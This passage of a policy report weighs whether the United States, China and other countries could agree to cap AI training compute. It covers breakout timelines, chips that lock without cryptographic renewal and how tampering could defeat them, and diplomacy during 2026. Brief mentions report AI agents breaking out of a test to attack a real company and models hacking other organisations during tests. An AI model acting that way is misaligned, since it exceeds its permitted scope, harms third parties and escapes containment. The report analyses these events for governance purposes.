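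Over time, inspectors have to detect cheating faster, which costs more, and after about 19 months the cost exceeds what the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to nearly 32 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months from the start to overtake it, which is too short for the agreement to work. Gan treats being overtaken, even temporarily, as a decisive loss. In Gan's example, the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after resuming training, so a government that cared only about the final outcome would have less to fear.

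### Chips that need permission to run

Some researchers want to build enforcement into the hardware, so that stopping a violator would not require bombing. Aarne and Petrie describe chips sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces agreed rules, for example by blocking training runs above a certain number of FLOP. The rules would expire, perhaps every three months, unless the main states signed a renewal with their cryptographic keys, and a chip without a valid renewal would lock.

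The renewal period would have to be short to prevent a breakout. In three months, 100,000 H100s could perform nearly 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the largest published run. In one week they could perform about 6 × 10²⁵. A shorter period would give a violator less time, but it would also leave less time to deal with a late signature or a political dispute.

If renewing the chips required every state's signature, any state could refuse to sign in order to force concessions from the others. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules when the states cannot agree on new ones. But with only three signatories, two could combine against the third, and with only the United States and China, a majority would require both. A state that broke the treaty could renew its own chips if either signature were enough, but requiring both would let each government switch off the other's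 chips by refusing to sign.

Secret tampering would be worse, because a state that found a flaw in the locks could free its own chips while its rival's stayed restricted, then refuse to sign any change to the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement that only verifies what chips are doing would probably be more stable than one that controls them, because the other side could respond at once. They think locks would be more useful if a violator could do decisive damage within hours, which they did not consider plausible in 2025. Locks could also disable chips that a government claimed to have lost, which would make smuggling less useful.

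Neither government would trust a lock that the other had designed. Aarne and Petrie propose putting two processors in each device, one from each side, and locking the chip if their results differ. In their illustration, this raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. To limit abuse, small clusters and approved uses of existing models could stay legal whatever the signatories decided, but Aarne and Petrie say early versions could hardly support this.

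The technology for locking chips is not ready. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists several unsolved technical problems and warns that early versions may have to compromise on security. A determined state could also try to make its own chips without locks, though this would be slow.

*AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, proposes a different way to undo a breakout. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and if the deal collapses, the computing power built since the deal began is destroyed. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the rival could do this with switches, or the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed.

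This would address the problem in Gan's example. If computing power doubled every six months, about 94% of it would be new after two years, and destroying that new computing power would return both countries to roughly where they started. But the switches would have to work even if an owner tried to disable them, and Canada and Mongolia would have to accept data centres that a powerful neighbour might one day attack.

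## Would the United States, China and others agree to a limit?

By early December 2026 neither the United States nor China had proposed a limit on training runs, and President Trump had promised to block any global rules that would hold AI back. The two governments had agreed only to talk about the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. About twenty other countries wanted an international institution with more power, but nearly all the companies that train frontier models are in the United States and China.

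### Who would have to sign

MIRI's agreement would begin with the United States and China and let other states join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with two powers. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Other states then won changes, including a binding article on disarmament talks, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. An AI treaty could also start with a text from the two leading powers and still give other states more say than MIRI's draft does.

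Finke's group of NATO states and China would have 33 members. It would include the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chipmaking machines, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which are just as important to the supply of chips. China would also be the only member outside the American-led alliance, so it would be unlikely to accept majority voting.

Taiwan would be a problem for any version of the agreement, because TSMC makes most of the relevant chips there, while China claims the island and most governments do not recognise it as a state. The IAEA, which recognised Beijing as China's only government in 1971, still inspects Taiwan's nuclear material under an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. A treaty body could monitor TSMC's factories under a similar arrangement if China allowed it.

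All 193 UN member states met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026 for the first session of a UN dialogue on AI, and they will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026). Such broad membership makes the UN useful for winning wide support for a text but poorly suited to settling a training cap, because a cap would require almost none of the 193 to change what they do.

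*Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, written by Oliver Guest for the think tank Rethink Priorities in 2023, describes a possible agreement centred on the United States and China called CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). Governments would forbid large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful systems that do not do what their makers intend, and would check one another's compliance. Since then, the two governments have held their first official talks on AI, and AI agents have for the first time broken out of a test to attack a real company, but neither government has moved towards training standards of this kind.

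### Calls for control

In September 2025 more than 200 politicians, Nobel laureates and other experts asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). A few weeks before that deadline, governments were not close to an agreement.

At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, President Emmanuel Macron urged the rich democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked for an international forum to set accepted testing standards. The week before, the Trump administration had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company took the models offline to comply. Macron welcomed the sign that American officials saw the models as dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to KSAT's *French president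 urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026).

Company leaders went further in September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, joined him, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman promised OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed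 Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for loss of control, a system for reporting incidents, and verification good enough for states to check one another's promises, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). None of these measures would cap the FLOP used in training. The support of leading companies still matters, as DuPont's did for the ozone treaty, although AI companies, unlike DuPont, have no substitute to sell.

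The most ambitious statement by governments was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses "capability thresholds". Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

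*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories, representing twenty countries and the European Commission. Eleven of the countries are in NATO, about a third of its members. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates signed, but the United States, China, France, Britain and India did not. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call creates no agency, sets no technical thresholds and requires no tests. It also does not ask for slower development. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported it because the risks cross borders. The leaders also stressed that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI.

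France and Britain stayed out partly because each wanted to lead its own effort. ChannelNews suggests this motive for France, whose foreign minister had asked the Security Council for global governance of AI. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, prefers to develop standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that soon after the Call, Macron proposed an international AI organisation to keep the best models from ending up in the hands of a few.

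Macron then gathered about 50 political leaders, researchers and company heads by video on 9 November. The meeting produced the Paris Call, a declaration signed by Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Global News counts Japan among the supporters, but Al Bayan does not list it as a signatory. Of the six signatories, only France had not already backed the Finnish and Norwegian text. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign.

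Seven companies joined the Paris Call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Under the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut models down, but the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which would be hard to reconcile with a single cap.

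Some critics of AI companies think a treaty is the wrong priority. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would instead enforce existing European law and American laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. Enforcement could start sooner than any treaty and would not need China's consent. But it would punish companies for causing harm or breaking rules, whereas a cap is meant to prevent dangerous models from being built, and it would do nothing about developers in China.

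### From Washington to Shenzhen

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the talks are not necessarily about systems smarter than people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other.

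Bessent, who had worked on the channel before the summit, set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said they would keep competing and should have no illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

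On 19 November Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent, who announced the presidents' unwritten understanding on military AI, said afterwards that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The chip dispute was unresolved when the leaders parted, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

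### The American and Chinese positions

Trump told the other Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle AI. According to the Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he takes this position because he believes that the United States leads the world in AI and that the technology is bringing extraordinary growth and is almost entirely good. He added that some bad elements need careful management.

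That position leaves room for restrictions if Washington controls them. The June order against foreign users of Anthropic's models was severe, and the export controls on chips have lasted four years. But the administration rejects giving an outside body a say over American companies. This rules out nearly all the drafts, including MIRI's, which would give China a veto over American runs above 10²² FLOP.

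China sounds more open to international rules. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". But Xi's speeches, as The Daily Jagran reports them, are mostly about access to AI. He encourages open-source AI, offers to help developing countries build their own capacity, and warns that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He has also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa.

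This programme conflicts with a training cap. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can train it further, so a treaty body would have to monitor more people and trace more models. China also has a diplomatic reason to favour openness, because it gives poorer countries an alternative to expensive American models, and a cap would limit what China could offer them. Xi's call for human control is compatible with a limit, but he has not asked for slower development, and China did not join the Call for Control.

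Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier to approve talks with China. That confidence also gives Trump less reason to accept a limit.

### Would a limit help the leader or the follower?

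American opponents of a limit fear that it would end their country's lead, while a Chinese official could see it as a way to make that lead permanent. Either could be right, depending on where the treaty sets the cap and what happens to existing models.

Suppose the best American model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the best Chinese one took 10²⁶. Under MIRI's draft, both countries would keep these models but could train nothing new above 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, it would be about 5.7 years before a legal Chinese run could match the American model, or longer if MIRI's ban on research slowed that progress. The United States would keep its lead for years, and China would have to rely on American companies for the best models. The order of June 2026 shows how quickly Washington could cut off that access.

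Under a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, American companies could not train models larger than those they already had, while a Chinese company could legally train one of the same size in about two months on 100,000 H100s. The United States would lose its lead in models without China having to outcompete it.

China would therefore have reason to want a high cap, or a rule like Miotti and Wasil's, which would also ban the use of existing models above the limit. The United States would do better with a low cap that let everyone keep their existing models. This is the reverse of what their public positions might suggest, since American companies would find a low cap the most painful. Even if the US government accepted the case for a limit, it would have to overcome opposition from its own industry to get the version that suited it best.

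Chips also complicate the bargain, because the United States has far more of them than China and a cap would make them less useful for training. MIRI's proposed limits on chip research would also keep Chinese manufacturers behind. China could ask for an end to American export controls in return. But every chip it bought would shorten its breakout time if the treaty collapsed, so the United States would probably insist on keeping the chips in declared facilities under foreign inspection.

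The history of nuclear arms control suggests that agreement is easier when the two sides are roughly equal. In 1946 the American delegate to the UN, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs only when the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb until 1949, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and the talks failed. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, and the two governments agreed to freeze their numbers.

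If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind, the gap in AI is much smaller than the nuclear gap was in 1946. But six months may look decisive to a government that expects superintelligence soon. A treaty that fixed China in second place might last no longer than the Washington Naval Treaty, which gave Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Resentment of that ratio was one reason Japan later left.

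These calculations would matter much less if both governments believed that nobody could control a superintelligence. Amodei and other executives have publicly called for slower development because of this danger, and the July attack on Hugging Face gave them a vivid example. Neither president has accepted their argument. In their remarks, Trump treats the danger as a small part of a very good technology, and Xi treats it as something the two countries can manage by coordinating.

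### Smaller steps

Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist. However, governments could adopt it in stages, and something roughly similar to some of its less demanding parts now exists.

| Part of MIRI's agreement | Nearest step by early December 2026 | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Regular decisions by the United States and China | The AI dialogue | Power to decide anything |
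| Answers to questions about suspicious activity | The incident channel | A definition of an incident and a duty to reply |
| Tests of new models | Planned exchange of testing methods, and the Paris Call | Foreign testers with access to models |
| An international technical body | The Call for Control's request to explore an institution | A mandate, a budget and the two main powers |
| A shared register of chips | National export controls | Any exchange of records |
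| Inspectors in data centres | None | Everything |
| A training cap | None | Everything |

The incident channel is the most concrete of these steps. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, gives an example of why it might be needed. If AI agents from one country got into sensitive infrastructure in the other, it is unclear how the first government could show that it had not ordered an attack. But the channel will be of little use until officials agree on what counts as an incident and who will answer. An investor in the same article asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would qualify.

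The United States and the Soviet Union took similar steps before their main arms treaties. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, five weeks before negotiators finished the Test Ban Treaty. In 1971, a year before the first missile limits, they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained event that might set off a nuclear weapon. That promise was more precise than anything the United States and China have published about their AI channel. These steps built habits of communication but did not produce the treaties. The Test Ban Treaty also needed years of negotiation, and the United States and China have not begun to negotiate over training runs.

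A hotline helps when both governments want to stop an accident, but a cap has to work when one of them is hiding something. The chip register would be a better test of whether they are ready for a limit, because each would have to reveal information the other could use. They could start small, for example by exchanging lists of their largest data centres, which satellites can probably find anyway.

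Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss these steps at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and the AI talks could suffer if it lapses. Britain, which takes over the G20 next, has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency, but it plans to work on testing standards and useful applications, not a limit on training. The UN dialogue resumes in May.
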